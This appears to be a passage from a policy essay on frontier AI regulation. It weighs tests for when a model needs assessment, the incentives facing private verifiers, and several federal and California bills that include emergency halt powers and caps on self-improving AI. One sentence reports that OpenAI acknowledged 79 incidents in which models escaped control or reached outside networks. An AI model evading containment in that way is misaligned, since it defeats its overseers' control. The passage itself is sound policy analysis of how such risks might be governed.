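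A purpose clause would state that the law exists to assess dangerous new abilities before the public can use them. If the law left "new model" undefined, a court guided by that clause would probably decide that Model 4.9 was a new model. But a clause that only guides interpretation would not easily let a court treat 8 percent as more than 10. To override an exact number, legislators would need something like the tax authorities' anti-avoidance rule. Officials could then order the assessment if a main purpose of the developer's choices was to escape it. A message asking engineers to stay under 10 percent would be strong evidence of that purpose, as would the late change of name.

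Under a trust judgment, the official decides whether to accept this developer's labels, without having to say anything about the model. Model 4.9 goes out immediately if she trusts the developer, but even the Portuguese update waits six weeks if she doesn't.

| Test | Result for Model 4.9 | A friendly official could | A hostile official could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable rule (10 percent) | No assessment | Avoid looking at the computing records | Audit the records repeatedly, but not order an assessment |
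| Standard ("substantially more capable") | Assessment | Accept weak tests as proof that little had changed | Call a critic's trivial improvement substantial |
| Purpose clause with an anti-avoidance rule | Assessment, if avoidance was a main purpose | Believe an explanation that lawyers wrote afterwards | Search years of messages for a careless remark |
| Trust judgment | Depends on the developer's reputation | Accept any label | Reject any label |

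A minimum requirement handles this case better than any of the four tests alone. The law could require a two-day screening test of biology skills before every release, whatever the developer calls the release, and a full assessment of any model that scores above a set level. Model 4.9 would score above that level and the Portuguese update would not. Somebody from outside the company would have to run or observe the screening.

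The other limits would apply once the investigator reached a finding. If she found that the developer had renamed the model to escape assessment, she would put this in writing, and a different official would decide on a penalty after the developer had replied. The finding would go on the developer's record and lead to extra inspections for, say, two years. It would not affect whether the developer could release its next model, which would face the same screening as any other developer's.

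### Licensed private verifiers

A government can also hand part of the judgment to private companies. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one. Private regulators could pay experts more than a public agency can, and competition would encourage them to find cheaper and better ways to check developers.

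*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. Developers certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

A developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. Even if every verifier is honest, this choice can make an unsafe safety framework more likely to be approved. Suppose there are five verifiers, each with a 20 percent chance of mistakenly approving the framework. If the government assigns one at random, the chance of approval is 20 percent. If the developer can consult all five and hire one that approves, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, assuming the verifiers' mistakes are independent.

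Verifiers who want repeat business may also become lenient deliberately. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, a random group of factories instead got auditors by lottery. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. The economists reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and that the factories reduced their pollution.

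AI assessments are harder to repeat than smoke measurements, because two competent experts can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. But most of the remedy would still apply, and ARI's blueprint includes much of it. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs. No verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. Government examiners would do all the work at first, since ARI thinks no healthy market for verification exists yet. If one emerged, each developer would eventually choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another.

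In the example with five verifiers, the developer can still find one that wrongly approves its framework 67 percent of the time. But if the government then assigns one of the other four at random, both approve in only about 8 percent of cases. If the two disagreed markedly, ARI would have the regulator investigate, and a finding of bad faith could affect a verifier's accreditation. Random assignment matters here too, because an official who could pick the second verifier might send the harshest one to a company she disliked.

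To discourage developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, Ball proposes that they lose their protection from lawsuits if the government revokes the licence of the verifier that certified them. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a verifier likely to lose its licence. But a government might hesitate to revoke a licence if this exposed several leading developers to lawsuits at once. ARI would give developers no legal protection for passing an examination.

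SB 813 would create a milder system in California. A commission would publish minimum standards and more demanding "advanced" ones, and specialist verifiers could assess models against the advanced ones. The bill wouldn't make a developer liable just for falling short of a standard. In the version the Assembly committee considered in July, the governor would have appointed five of the seven commissioners, two of them from businesses that develop or use AI. Encode, an advocacy group, objected to one branch of government having so much influence, and the bill's author agreed to give the legislature two appointments. The California Chamber of Commerce thought seven people could not know enough about every industry. It also complained that the commission might in effect make regulations without the usual public comment and court review.

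The California legislature passed the bill, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. By mid-September, Governor Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

### Federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the draft relies heavily on verifiers. A large developer would hire a licensed verifier twice a year to check whether it obeyed the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. ARI would let verifiers check compliance but would always leave adequacy to the government, because how much safety is enough is a public choice. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards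 and Innovation would license the verifiers, read their findings and refer problems to the attorney general. The summary mentions no power for the center to block a model.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the same project. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), the bill would let an under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license verifiers and adjust the computing threshold. That is a lot of discretion, but rules of this kind apply to all large developers at once. Federal agencies also normally have to invite comments on a rule and may have to defend it in court. A hostile official might find it easier to pressure one developer through its verifier, whose licence she controls.

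Anthropic has published one position on blocking models and circulated another. In June its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of any model that posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". It supported giving the government more power to do this than existing proposals in Congress offered, with safeguards against misuse. In an essay from the same month, quoted by the Assembly committee, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which need the FAA's approval.

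The comparison with aircraft also supports ARI's caution about delegation. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about a flight-control system. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

The bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress was narrower. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, so developers could choose lenient ones more easily than under the FRONTIER Act. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of its bill, which would have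 overridden some state laws.

The words "significant" and "imminent" could lead to opposite results. If testers found that a model could guide a small group through making a biological weapon, but nobody knew of a group that was trying, the risk would be significant, but a judge might well decide that it wasn't imminent and let the release go ahead. On the other hand, officials who wanted to withdraw Fable under the circulated bill would have had to show a judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after its experience with the Pentagon, and it would also benefit commercially if models were hard for the government to block.

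ARI tries to allow for both dangers. Only senior officials in named offices could issue an emergency order to halt training, internal use or a release. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would also lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. An official with weak evidence could therefore disrupt a company's work for three days, but could hardly do so for months.

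A different part of ARI's blueprint could undo that protection. It would require each developer's framework to include conditions for stopping work. ARI gives the example of halting development or deployment until a dispute over a safeguard's adequacy is resolved. If an official could start such a dispute, she could stop a model without evidence of imminent harm and without a 72-hour limit. Congress could close this gap by applying the same deadline and court review to those halts.

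ARI does use good faith for smaller decisions. It would protect a developer that found and corrected errors in its own filings in good faith, and would never penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone. Officials would judge one past act from documents, and a mistake would do little harm.

### California's December bills

California began to consider stronger powers in September, when Newsom issued an order setting a November deadline for studying a "kill switch" for frontier AI (Rijo, 2026, *Newsom sets November 16 deadline to study frontier AI kill switch*). His administration published its recommendations on November 18. Lawmakers introduced several bills on December 7, the first day of the new session. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes two of them, AB 1 and SB 27, as carrying out those recommendations and sometimes going further.

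AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, the state's existing law. In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the bill, explains that developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would assign embedded evaluators to the large developers, which now choose their own. Developers could no longer shop for a lenient evaluator, but the state could, so the method of assignment matters.

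California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or obtain information about one. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials could use this power to stop a model's training. A power tied to a particular incident is harder to misuse than a general power over dangerous models. But if officials have to wait for an incident, they can't act when a test reveals a danger that hasn't yet caused one.

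The roles are partly separate, since the Office of Emergency Services belongs to the governor's office, while the attorney general, who brings lawsuits under SB 53, is elected independently. This may matter because Attorney General Rob Bonta is already in conflict with one developer. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that he sued OpenAI in November for allegedly failing to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. Bonta also sponsors both bills. He may simply be responding to the same events in court and in the legislature, but OpenAI would have reason to worry if he could also halt its training.

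SB 27, a bill from Senator Josh Becker, targets AI systems that build more capable successors. It would cap the share of computing that large developers could use for building successors this way and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Before imposing a limit, the office would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The Pentagon treated a similar duty as a formality when it excluded Anthropic, so this safeguard depends on judges' willingness to examine the findings.

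The caps don't require officials to trust developers, because independent evaluators would verify each developer's monthly report on its computing. But a cap on the share of computing used for self-improvement is easy to get around. Under a 30 percent cap, a developer with 100,000 chips could use 30,000 for self-improvement. If it added 50,000 chips, mostly to serve customers, it could use 45,000. The state could instead set absolute limits, which Mowshowitz thinks the bill might allow. A developer could also relabel research as safety work, since training a model to follow instructions better can make it both safer and more capable.

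Mowshowitz endorses both bills and expects critics to call them regulatory capture because the strict rules apply only to the leading developers. He replies that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, since smaller competitors would escape the restrictions. This argument is persuasive for the caps. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a companion proposal would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A complete ban could leave officials less discretion than any of the other proposals, but it would stop even the most careful developer.

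| Proposal | Who could act | What they would have to show | Main check on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | The attorney general, after a referral from the federal center | A problem arising from a verifier's audit | Court, in an enforcement case |
| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary of commerce, through rules and verifiers' licences | Reasons for each rule | Public comment and court challenges to rules |
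| Anthropic's June framework | The government | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | Safeguards against misuse of the power |
| Anthropic's circulated bill | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | The court decides |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials in named offices | Present or imminent severe harm | Lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
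| AB 1 | California's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident to contain or investigate | Court challenge by the developer |
| SB 27 | The same office | Findings, after considering milder options | Quarterly review and court challenge |

### Carnegie's advice on SB 53

SB 53 will stay in force whatever happens to these bills, and officials still have to decide how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives them advice. The "trust" in its title means that SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices. This trust is the same for every company and doesn't depend on anyone's character.

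The report stresses early choices by officials that affect every developer, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed safety frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. If officials settle these questions publicly in advance, they will have fewer chances to favour one company later. Detail matters most in the case of the relabelled model. An official can check whether a developer has followed a framework that specifies which changes require a new assessment, but if the developer only commits to retest after "significant" changes, she has to guess whether it means it.

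Carnegie's report also recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Incident reporting clearly needs to improve, since Bauer-Kahan writes that nobody is sure whether even the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's reporting threshold.

Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, who advised on it, to OpenAI. ARI would restrict job moves between examiners and the developers they examine, but overly strict limits might make it hard for the regulator to hire anyone who understands frontier AI.
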